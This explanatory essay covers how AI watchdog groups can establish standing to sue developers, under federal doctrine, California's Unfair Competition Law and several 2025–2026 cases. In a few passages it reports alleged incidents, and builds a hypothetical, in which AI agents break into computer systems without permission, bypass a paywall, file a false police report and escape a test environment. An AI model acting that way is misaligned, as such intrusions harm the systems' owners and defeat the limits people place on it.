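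**A testing service.** Hospitals pay a nonprofit to test chatbots. A developer tells the nonprofit that the developer's service is running one version of a model after switching it to another. This makes the nonprofit's reports wrong, so it spends $40,000 repeating the tests and refunds two hospitals. The nonprofit would probably have standing to seek damages because, as in *Havens*, false information damaged a service it already provided. The claim should also survive Bress's reading. He might object that no statute gave the nonprofit a right to truthful information, as one did for HOME, but people who lost money by relying on a lie could sue for fraud long before *Havens*.

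If the nonprofit had suspected the lie and run the extra tests to expose it, a judge could see the $40,000 as the cost of a campaign. To get an injunction, it would have to show that the developer was likely to mislead it again. It could not use this injury to challenge the release of a dangerous model, because a plaintiff needs standing for each claim and each remedy.

**A group denied information.** Suppose Congress required developers to publish their safety frameworks and let anyone sue if they did not. If a watchdog sued a developer that had published nothing, its best precedent would be *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998). A group of voters believed that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, legally had to disclose its donors and political spending. The Supreme Court held that the voters were injured because they were denied information that would have helped them evaluate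 candidates, even though millions of other voters lacked it too. As with requests for government records, the plaintiffs sought information that the law entitled them to see.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limits this argument. A credit reporting company had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court let people sue over the false warning if the company had sent it to a business. Another 6,332 people could not sue over the warnings, because the company had kept theirs in its own files. The Court held that Congress can create new legal rights, but that violating one doesn't automatically cause a concrete injury. It added that people who are denied legally required information must show some adverse effect from not having it.

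A judge took a similar approach when two news publishers sued OpenAI, alleging that it had illegally removed details such as authors' names from their articles before training its models. The judge dismissed the case because removing the details without distributing the articles had not concretely harmed the publishers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024). The judge later refused to let the publishers amend their complaint to add more facts about how OpenAI had used their work, as Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported.

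The imagined watchdog would therefore have a reasonable but uncertain case. It should explain what the missing framework stopped it from doing, such as finishing a safety comparison that school districts use to choose a chatbot. Its case would be much weaker if it wanted the document only to prove that the developer had broken the law. A cautious judge might also limit *Akins* to information that voters need.

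SB 53 does not currently give outsiders this opportunity. A California group also could not normally sue a California company in federal court under state law alone, because the two sides must come from different states and more than $75,000 must be at stake.

### Who can sue over a risk that everyone shares

The case for strict standing is that judges should not supervise policy on behalf of anyone who dislikes it. In *Hippocratic Medicine*, Kavanaugh argued that elected officials can weigh many interests, while a court hears only the parties in front of it. He also wrote that standing protects the people most affected by a decision by letting them choose whether and how to challenge it. An AI watchdog that lost a badly prepared case could set an unhelpful precedent for people later injured by a model.

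Much of this reasoning concerns lawsuits against the government. It applies less well to suits between private parties, because a judge who orders a company to keep a promise isn't overruling an elected official. But in *TransUnion* the Supreme Court gave a related reason for applying the rule to suits against companies too. Officials who choose which violations of the law to pursue answer to the public for those choices, but private plaintiffs with no injury would not answer to anyone.

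Looser standing rules would also help an AI watchdog's opponents. A group that wanted faster AI development could spend a little money criticising a new safety regulation and then sue to block it. Public Citizen, which is now suing five AI developers, filed a brief in *Hippocratic Medicine* urging the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling against the FDA. So did the attorneys general Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings. The FDA won because the associations suing it lacked standing.

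The case against strict standing is that a serious danger may have no eligible plaintiff until it is too late. If a model had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in the United States, the expected number of deaths would be about 330,000. Yet each person would face only a 0.1% risk, which a judge would probably consider too speculative. A customer overcharged by $10 would have a clearer injury. Developers' leaders increasingly warn that AI could threaten human existence, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* raises the question of whether anyone can sue before a disaster.

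*Akins* shows that an injury can be concrete even when millions of people share it. The greater obstacle for AI cases is that the worst harms are uncertain and have not happened. A judge can't easily estimate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by large factors. This uncertainty gives courts a practical reason to be cautious, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

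The U.S. Supreme Court has rejected the argument that an organisation should have standing because nobody else can sue, which it calls the "if not us, who?" argument. The Court doubted that nobody else could challenge the mifepristone rules. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the associations would not have standing even if nobody else could sue, because the Constitution leaves some issues to the political process.

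That reply works better for mifepristone than for frontier AI. The FDA's decisions were public, so voters and legislators could judge them, while only the developer knows much of what matters about a model's safety. Hunt had tried the political route first, promoting AI safety legislation in Hawaii without success. But SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show that legislatures can act before a catastrophe. A legislature that wanted outside monitors to do more could give the public a right to specific safety information and a right to sue for it. Groups that can't meet the federal test may also be able to sue in state courts, which Article III doesn't bind. California, for example, applies a different rule.

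## Suing in California state court

A small group that wants to bring its own suit against a developer has its best chance in California state court. The state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets an organisation sue over a business practice that wasn't aimed at it. The organisation still has to show that it lost something, but diverted staff time can be enough, which is no longer true in federal court.

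### What the law forbids and what a plaintiff can win

The UCL covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a plaintiff has to prove only one of the three.

"Unlawful" has the widest reach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, Evans (2023) explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the UCL "borrows" rules from other laws and lets plaintiffs sue over violations of them. For example, if a developer sells a product that breaks a state safety rule, a private plaintiff may be able to sue under the UCL, using that rule to show that the sale was unlawful, even if the rule doesn't mention private lawsuits.

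A practice can be "unfair" even if no other law forbids it. California's appeals courts disagree about how to decide whether a practice is unfair when the plaintiff isn't a competitor. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Others require the plaintiff to connect the unfairness to a policy in existing law, which gives businesses more warning of what they can't do.

A "fraudulent" practice is one likely to deceive the public. The plaintiff normally has to show that it relied on the false statement, for example by buying something because of it. A watchdog usually sues because it didn't believe the company, so this part of the law is awkward for it to use.

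The UCL's remedies are much narrower than its prohibitions. A private plaintiff can seek an injunction or restitution (the return of money or property the defendant took from it), but not damages. Only public officials can collect civil penalties. Restitution is useless to a watchdog that never paid the developer, because the money it spent on its response went to its own staff. The watchdog can still seek an injunction that mainly protects the public. The UCL doesn't provide for lawyers' fees, but another California law lets a judge award them to a party whose case has significantly benefited the public.

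### Proposition 64 and the doctors' lost hours

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL suit on behalf of the general public, even if the practice they challenged had not harmed them. Critics complained that lawyers were suing small businesses without a client or any evidence that someone had been harmed. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, under which a private plaintiff can sue only if the practice caused it an injury in fact and cost it money or property. The loss must be economic, but even a trivial one is enough if the plaintiff can identify it.

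Proposition 64 also stopped organisations from relying on their members' losses. This closed off the usual route for unions and professional associations, but didn't affect groups without members, which could never use it. Whether it is a doctors' association with 37,000 members or a watchdog with none, the organisation itself must now prove that it suffered a loss.

The California Medical Association was in that position when it sued the health insurer Aetna in 2012. Aetna had adopted a policy to reduce how often its contracted doctors referred patients to providers outside its network, and threatened to drop doctors who didn't comply. The association thought this interfered with medical judgement. Its general counsel estimated that staff had diverted 200 to 250 hours to the problem. They investigated the policy to advise doctors and the public, and wrote a three-page guide for doctors.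 They also contacted Aetna on doctors' behalf and asked two state regulators to act.

Two lower courts ruled against the association. The appeals court reasoned that the association normally helped doctors, so almost any advocacy group could sue if such work counted as a loss. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision. Evans wrote that an organisation has limited staff time, so when it moves people to a new threat, it loses the value of the work they would otherwise have done. That loss counted even though the staff were on salaries and Aetna's policy had not added to the payroll.

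The hours count only if the organisation had a genuine mission before the dispute began and spent the time responding to a practice it believed threatened that mission. Time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it doesn't count, because otherwise any group could create its own injury by suing.

Aetna objected that the association had chosen to oppose the policy, so the policy had not caused the loss. Evans answered that Aetna could easily have foreseen that doctors would alert the state's leading medical association, which would try to help them. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a bail agency had spent money investigating an unlicensed rival. The agency lost because it had spent the money to gather evidence for its lawsuit.

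An earlier appeals court decision, which Evans cited with approval, involved work closer to that of an AI watchdog. The Animal Legal Defense Fund had campaigned for California's ban on selling foie gras. When it learned that a restaurant was still serving the dish, it moved staff from other projects to investigate and spent months urging the local authorities to enforce the ban. The court let the group sue the restaurant on the basis of that work.

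A group may still lose, even on standing. The medical association had presented only enough evidence to take the question of standing to trial, and the court took no position on whether Aetna had broken the law.

### Sorting the hours of a three-person group

The association's 200 to 250 hours come to about five or six weeks of one person's work. No minimum applies, so a much smaller organisation doesn't have to match that figure.

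Suppose a three-person charity has advised schools on classroom software since 2023. In March 2027, a developer's AI agents begin entering school districts' record systems without permission. Over the next six weeks, the charity's staff spend 270 hours on the incident and postpone a guide to tutoring software. The table sorts those hours under the rule in the Aetna case.

| Work | Hours | Does it count? | Reason |
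|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a guide on how schools can block the agents | 60 | Yes | It counters the practice, as the doctors' guide did |
| Answering schools' questions | 45 | Yes | It helps the people the charity already served |
| Asking the developer to stop | 15 | Yes | It tries to solve the problem without a lawsuit |
| Writing to state officials | 30 | Yes | The medical association's letter to regulators counted |
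| Finding out which systems the agents entered | 40 | Probably | It counts if the charity needed the answer to advise schools |
| Running further tests at a lawyer's request | 35 | No | The purpose is to produce evidence |
| Choosing a law firm and checking the draft complaint | 25 | No | This is preparation for the lawsuit |
| Mentioning the incident in a talk planned months earlier | 20 | Probably not | The charity would have given the talk anyway |

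The charity has 150 hours that clearly count, worth $6,000 at $40 an hour. If a judge also accepts the 40 hours of investigation, the total rises to $7,600. The exact sum hardly matters for standing, so the charity should leave out doubtful hours that the developer could easily challenge.

Good records matter more. The charity should keep its founding documents and earlier publications to show that it advised schools before the dispute. Each day, staff should write down what they did, for whom and why, and which company and product were involved. The charity also needs the old work plan for the tutoring guide, because the claim depends on the work its staff stopped doing. It should record work on the lawsuit separately, starting with its first conversation with a lawyer.

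The medical association had weaker records than this. An employee testified before trial that the association was still working out the cost of its response, and Aetna argued that the judge should disregard the later estimate of 200 to 250 hours. The court accepted the estimate at that stage, but a small group would be unwise to rely on such an estimate. The defendant may also obtain the group's emails through discovery, and a message such as "log some hours so we can sue" could ruin an otherwise sound claim.

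A group that only lobbies would find it harder to qualify than this charity. Evans noted that the medical association was defending its service to doctors and patients, not merely its ability to lobby officials on abstract issues. She also doubted that a newly formed group with a vague mission and "a brief stint of advocacy" could qualify. An AI watchdog can strengthen its position if, before any dispute begins, it does work that other people use, such as advising schools or answering calls from users.

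### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit under the UCL in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to forbid the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best one on that date. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the nonprofits also want to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable AI. LASST is among the firms and groups representing them.

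The groups argue that the companies' conduct is both unlawful and unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they object to:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
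- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

They tie these practices to three California policies, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). One favours the safe development of frontier AI, another protects computers from unauthorised access, and the third forbids businesses from creating a public nuisance.

The groups base their standing on diverted resources. Boston 25 News reported their claim that they had to move resources from planned work to address the harms threatened by each company's models. Hayes, in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*, quoted them as describing "near-daily crises". Their argument closely follows the Aetna decision, but they will eventually have to prove the diversion with records like the charity's.

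Some of the four groups should find it easier than others to show standing. Public Citizen was a consumer group decades before these companies existed. Heat Initiative's chief executive said the group had spent years fighting for protections for children online, in a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. The Alliance for Secure AI works on AI risk full time, so it would have to show which of its other AI projects it put aside. If at least one of the four has standing, the case can probably continue.

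Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies mainly on two kinds of evidence, incidents and admissions. The plaintiffs begin with the July attack on Hugging Face, which they say OpenAI did not discover until days later. They also describe AI agents that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission. They say other agents sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The plaintiffs took these accounts from news reports, so they will need testimony or documents to prove them at trial.

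The admissions come from the companies' leaders and documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs also quote a Google DeepMind paper that described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". Common Dreams reported that the plaintiffs also cite employees who resigned over safety.

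A company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist, and courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a defendant's own statements against it. But an executive who says that AI might end civilisation has not admitted breaking a law. Some of the quotations are also old. Sam Altman said in 2015, long before OpenAI had a product like ChatGPT, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". And if the suit succeeds because executives spoke frankly, their lawyers will tell them to say less, even though outside monitors depend on that frankness.

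Hetzscholdt found the incidents more persuasive than the argument built on them. He objected that the plaintiffs treat a developer's incomplete understanding of its models as if it meant the developer couldn't control them. People use medicines and aircraft that nobody can predict perfectly, because regulators and makers can still limit the risks. This is a reasonable objection to the freeze, though agents have already escaped a test environment, which is evidence that some of the limits on AI don't work.

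Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no defence filing or ruling, and the copy of the complaint it reviewed had no case number. The companies' first move in state court would probably be a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because it fails in law even if every alleged fact is true.

### Borrowing a law that only the attorney general enforces

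SB 53 is the obvious law to borrow for a UCL claim when a developer breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, but that may not prevent a private UCL suit. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue a supermarket chain over cigarette sales to children, although the criminal law underlying the claim gave private parties no right to sue. A year later, in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular*, the court explained that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

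AI developers' best precedent comes from insurance law. California doesn't allow private suits under its statute on unfair insurance practices, and *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013) confirmed that plaintiffs can't avoid this by bringing a UCL claim based only on a violation of that statute. A developer would argue that legislators made the same choice in SB 53. The law gives one official the power to punish violations and keeps incident reports confidential, and the developer would say that private suits would upset that compromise.

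The wording of SB 53 favours the watchdogs. It reserves only the penalties for the attorney general, and private plaintiffs can't collect penalties under the UCL anyway. It also lacks the clause that legislators added to California's 2018 consumer privacy law to stop plaintiffs from using the UCL to enforce it. A watchdog that wants a developer to follow a specific promise in its framework therefore has a respectable argument, but California's courts have yet to settle the question.

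SB 53 gives much less support to a freeze. It requires developers to publish reports when they release new frontier models, so the companies can argue that legislators clearly meant to permit those releases. The four groups could reply that regulating an activity doesn't make every version of it lawful. That reply is convincing only for a model that breaks SB 53's rules.

By suing over computer hacking, the groups avoid the problem with SB 53 but face a different one. California's computer crime law mostly applies to people who access a system knowingly, and the companies will say that they neither ordered the intrusions nor knew about them. The groups cite another state law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But losing that defence doesn't mean that a company knew what its agents were doing. The groups would have a stronger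 case over intrusions that happened after a company learned of earlier ones and kept deploying similar agents.

### Whether a feared disaster is a public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or the safe use of property. The four groups cite past incidents and future harm, according to Hindustan Times.

The most useful precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay to remove lead hazards, even in homes where no child had fallen ill yet. The case shows that courts can act against a nuisance to prevent future injuries. The defendant's knowledge also matters, and the AI executives' warnings are good evidence of it.

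The companies would answer that the paint was already on the walls, while the models the groups want to stop don't exist yet. They could cite *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), in which neighbouring property owners sued over jet fuel tanks at an airport. A California appeals court held that fear of an explosion was not enough for a private nuisance claim, which requires interference with the plaintiff's own use of land. A judge might well apply the same reasoning to a public nuisance claim. The danger from an untrained model is also much harder to estimate than the danger from a fuel tank.

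A judge must also weigh the conduct's benefits, and the companies will cite those in medicine and science. They could add that private parties can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in a special way. The groups would reply that they are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which has its own standing test.

The nuisance claim is strongest against agents that are already breaking into other people's systems. Those intrusions have victims, and a judge can examine what went wrong. The claim is much weaker as a reason to ban every more capable model, including one its developer has made safer. Even if the groups prove a nuisance, they would still have to persuade the judge that a court could order and supervise a freeze.

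### Who caused the lost hours

Aetna's policy came from one company and affected a definite group of doctors. The November suit involves five companies, and many other firms make AI products that could take up an advocacy group's time. Google could fairly ask which hours a group lost because of Google, and hours spent responding to an attack by an OpenAI model would not count. Each group should therefore be able to link at least some of its work to each defendant.

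The group must also have spent the hours responding to the practice it wants to stop. A group that helped victims of AI hacking lost time because of models that already exist. That group would find it harder to show that it lost time because companies were researching superintelligence, unless it had moved staff to respond to that research.

A more ambitious defence would attack the Aetna decision itself. Proposition 64 took its injury requirement from federal law, and Evans relied partly on federal cases that let organisations sue after diverting resources. One of them was *Roommate.com*, which the Ninth Circuit has since overruled on this point. The US Supreme Court has also rejected the wider theory. The companies can argue that the federal law behind California's rule no longer supports it.

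A San Francisco trial judge can't accept that argument, because California's trial courts must follow the state's Supreme Court. The companies would have to raise it on appeal. The groups could then answer persuasively that voters in 2004 adopted federal law as courts understood it at the time. Evans also relied on California decisions about what counts as an economic loss, and changes in federal law don't affect those. Still, a ruling against the groups on this point could take away the best route into court for every small watchdog in the state.

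### If the companies move the case to federal court

If the plaintiffs could have filed a state case in federal court, defendants generally have 30 days after formally receiving the complaint to move it there, which is called removal. The five companies might prefer a federal judge, but they would have trouble removing the case.

Companies sued in state court normally can't move the case to federal court on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states if one of the companies is a citizen of the state where the plaintiffs sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. The four groups also sued only under state law. The companies could argue that a federal law overrides California's, but a federal defence usually isn't enough to move a case.

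The companies' best argument for moving the case to federal court is that deciding it would require a judge to resolve an important question of federal law. In *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), the US Supreme Court allowed removal of a state claim over land because it depended on the meaning of a federal tax law. An order to stop frontier development would clearly affect the national interest, including national security and the national economy. But the companies would need to identify a federal legal question in the groups' own claims, and the groups seem to have avoided one by relying on California's policies. A group that relied on the federal hacking statute instead would make removal easier.

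The companies might also argue that they were acting under federal officers, which can allow some government contractors to move a case to federal court. They would need to connect the disputed conduct to their government work. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a cigarette company could not move a case merely because federal officials regulated it closely. Taking part in the White House's voluntary testing framework is an even weaker connection.

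Even if the companies succeeded in moving the case to federal court, they would have to show that the groups have standing under the stricter federal test, since a federal court has no power over the case otherwise. If the judge found that the groups lack standing, federal law would require the judge to return the case to state court in San Francisco, not dismiss it. The companies would have spent months and legal fees without changing the court, although the delay would be harder on a small nonprofit than on Google.

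If the case stayed in federal court, the companies could also invoke the rule that a plaintiff can't get some UCL remedies if ordinary damages would be adequate. HackerNoon's *The OpenAI Case* (2023) reproduces a filing in which OpenAI made this argument in another lawsuit. The argument should have less force here because the groups want to prevent a catastrophe, and damages wouldn't be adequate after one that killed most of the people entitled to them.

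## Acting through other people's cases

An organisation that can't show a loss of its own can still work through a case that someone else is entitled to bring. It can represent a person whom a product harmed, act as lawyer for a group with members, or offer the judge an argument. It can also wait for two rich opponents to go to trial and read the documents they have to produce. It gives up control, though, because the clients or the main parties decide what to ask for and when to stop.

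### Representing an injured client

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into sexual conversations and prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. The Tech Justice Law Project and a private firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* for her that October. Neither could have sued in its own name, but Garcia clearly had standing to sue over her son's death.

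Her lawyers treated the app as a defective product. In most US states, a company that sells a dangerously defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the company took reasonable care. The complaint alleged that the designers had made the characters seem like real people, let children in without adequate age checks and failed to warn parents. The lawyers also sued Google, which had employed the app's founders to work on chatbot technology and later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Suing over design helps plaintiffs get evidence, because design decisions leave internal records that they can demand in discovery.

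The companies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. They compared the app to older media such as video games and music. Courts had rejected similar lawsuits over those media, including one from parents who blamed their son's suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song.

In May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed. She agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had listed other protected media without explaining why the words a language model strings together are expressive. Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age checks, though not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

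Conway put off deciding whether chatbots have free-speech protection until the parties had produced evidence, and her ruling doesn't bind other judges. The companies had a respectable argument that people choose to read a chatbot's answers much as they choose to read a book, and that a government that could freely punish those answers could suppress political ones. The counterargument is that no person means what a chatbot tells a particular child, so there may be no speaker to protect.

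Tech Justice Law relies on the simpler principle that conduct that would be illegal for a human shouldn't become immune because software carries it out. A court could accept this without deciding whether the output is speech, because people are sometimes liable for what they say, such as when they solicit a child for sex.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to a filing on 7 January 2026. The defendants also settled four other families' cases. The terms were confidential, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI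 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

### When the client's interests and the organisation's differ

A lawyer can advise for or against a settlement, but the client decides. The client may want money soon and may dread a trial about their child's private messages. The organisation would usually prefer a published appeals court ruling that other plaintiffs could rely on, and internal documents that anyone could read. A confidential settlement can satisfy the client completely without producing a ruling or making the documents public.

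The cases that would set the most useful precedents are often the ones a company has most reason to settle. Suppose a bereaved parent has a 40% chance of winning $5 million at trial, so the claim is worth $2 million on average. If the company offers $3 million in a confidential settlement, the parent has good reason to accept. The company may be glad to pay it. If losing would encourage other families to bring claims worth $20 million in total, a trial would cost the company 40% of $25 million, or $10 million on average.

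Nothing public suggests that Garcia and her lawyers disagreed. In September 2025, she told a Senate subcommittee about her son's death, so she had done a lot to publicise the danger before she settled. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters that November. The settlement's terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires the company to keep that rule.

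Legal fees can also create a conflict between a client and a nonprofit lawyer. In *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), Idaho offered a class of disabled children almost everything they had sued for if their legal aid lawyer gave up any claim to fees. The lawyer felt ethically bound to accept, and the US Supreme Court upheld the settlement. An organisation that budgets on winning fees can therefore receive none even when its client gets a good settlement.

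The organisation can manage some of this by explaining its aims in writing before it takes the case. It can suggest that the client ask for published safety changes, or at least for the freedom to talk about what happened, but the client may still trade these for money. Lawyers' ethics rules in most states forbid a settlement in which the lawyer promises not to bring similar cases, so the organisation can look for another client after a settlement. *In re Primus* (1978) protects nonprofit lawyers who write to possible clients to offer free help. In May 2026 Tech Justice Law and two partners sued OpenAI on behalf of parents whose son died of an overdose after consulting ChatGPT, which may give an appeals court another chance to consider some of the questions the Garcia settlement left open.

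### Acting for people who live near the harm

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, has twice used the Clean Air Act against xAI's gas turbines in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It has members who live beside the power plants that supply the company's data centres.

At the first site, the NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue. xAI was then applying for permits for 15 turbines, though the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, said the site had as many as 35, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The threat of a lawsuit may have sped this up, but xAI had applied for those 15 permits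 before the notice and might have removed the other turbines anyway.

The second dispute concerns a plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue polluters, usually after giving 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The wait gives the company time to comply and the authorities time to bring their own case. If the authorities bring a case and pursue it diligently, the private suit generally can't go ahead. The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later, on 14 April.

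The NAACP alleges in its complaint that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines without the necessary permits. A company must get a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, and must then fit the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. It wants the court to shut the turbines down until xAI has permits, and to impose penalties.

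The complaint is also a good model for showing associational standing. The NAACP's Mississippi organisation has more than 12,000 members, but its lawyers described a handful who live near the plant. One, a nurse, rents a home less than a mile away and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple about five and a half miles away use their garden less and have talked about moving. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted similar evidence from people who avoided a river because they reasonably feared its pollution, so the NAACP's members don't have to prove that the turbines made them ill.

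The Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, both nonprofit law firms, represent the NAACP, and neither needs members in Southaven to do so. A small AI watchdog with lawyers could do the same work, and one without lawyers could supply technical research.

xAI argued that the turbines were exempt because they stood on trailers and were therefore "mobile". Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company the same in July 2025. In Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), the company's other arguments were that the NAACP couldn't sue on its members' behalf and that only the executive branch can enforce federal law.

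Judge Debra Brown rejected all of this on 30 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She found that the regulator had made its position clear to xAI but that the court didn't have to follow it, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). The EPA itself had written in January that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026).

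The federal government also tried to end the case. In June the Justice Department asked to join the suit and have it dismissed, and submitted a Pentagon declaration that the availability of xAI's model was "a matter of paramount national security". On 19 October Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal, as Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

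An appeal could have consequences well beyond turbines. Nearly every major federal environmental law allows private suits, and the developers of two Texas data centres made a similar constitutional argument in November, according to *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits* (Mehta, 2026). If higher courts accepted that only the executive may enforce federal law, Congress would struggle to give outside monitors a right to sue over unsafe models.

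The NAACP has won the main rulings so far but has not stopped the turbines, whose number had grown to 69 by October. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply until the case ends, but Brown had not decided that request when she refused to dismiss the suit. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports that the company announced in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year. Mississippi's regulator responded to the October ruling by pointing out that it was not a party to the case or bound by the order, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

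The penalties alone might not change much. They can reach $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, compared with the $20 billion investment xAI has announced in Southaven. Several violations would cost more, but an order to switch off the turbines would be a much greater threat to the company.

Even a complete victory would change how xAI gets its electricity but not how it tests Grok. A group worried about advanced AI might welcome any delay, but the people it was acting for would want clean air. If xAI offered them a properly permitted plant with good pollution controls, they would have good reason to accept, even if the plant let xAI train larger models.

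### Giving the judges an argument

A group can file an amicus brief without having a client. In a federal appeals court, a private group must disclose whether a party wrote or paid for any of the brief. The group can't add claims to the case or appeal if its side loses, and the judges can ignore the brief. The most useful briefs offer something the main parties are badly placed to provide, such as an account of how a ruling would affect other laws.

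In *xAI v. Bonta*, outside groups are defending AB 2013, California's law on training data. Since January 2026, the law has required developers whose generative AI is available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics. These include who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. Developers don't have to publish the data or the model. The law has no enforcement section, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026).

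xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that California was forcing it to speak, taking its trade secrets without compensation and enforcing a law too vague to follow. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its trade secrets only in generalities and had not explained how its datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. Bernal did not finally uphold the law, because he had to decide only whether xAI was likely to win.

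On free speech, Bernal reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between companies' models. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces this part of the ruling. The classification affects how much California has to prove.

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling reason for the law, and no way to achieve it that interferes less with speech | xAI |
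| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without burdening much more speech than it needs to | Bernal applied it |
| The *Zauderer* test, for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden | California and LASST |

The last test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose adverts had not told clients that they might owe costs if they lost.

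In their brief, LASST and its 28 co-signers argue that *Zauderer* covers AB 2013 because the summaries the law requires resemble ingredient lists. S.T.O.P., one of the signatories, says the brief cites California's interests in privacy and in preventing the sexual exploitation of children, since investigators have found abuse images in training datasets. The signatories also point out that xAI has already complied with the law without apparent harm to its business. This is probably the brief's most persuasive point, because xAI's own conduct is evidence against its claim of a heavy burden.

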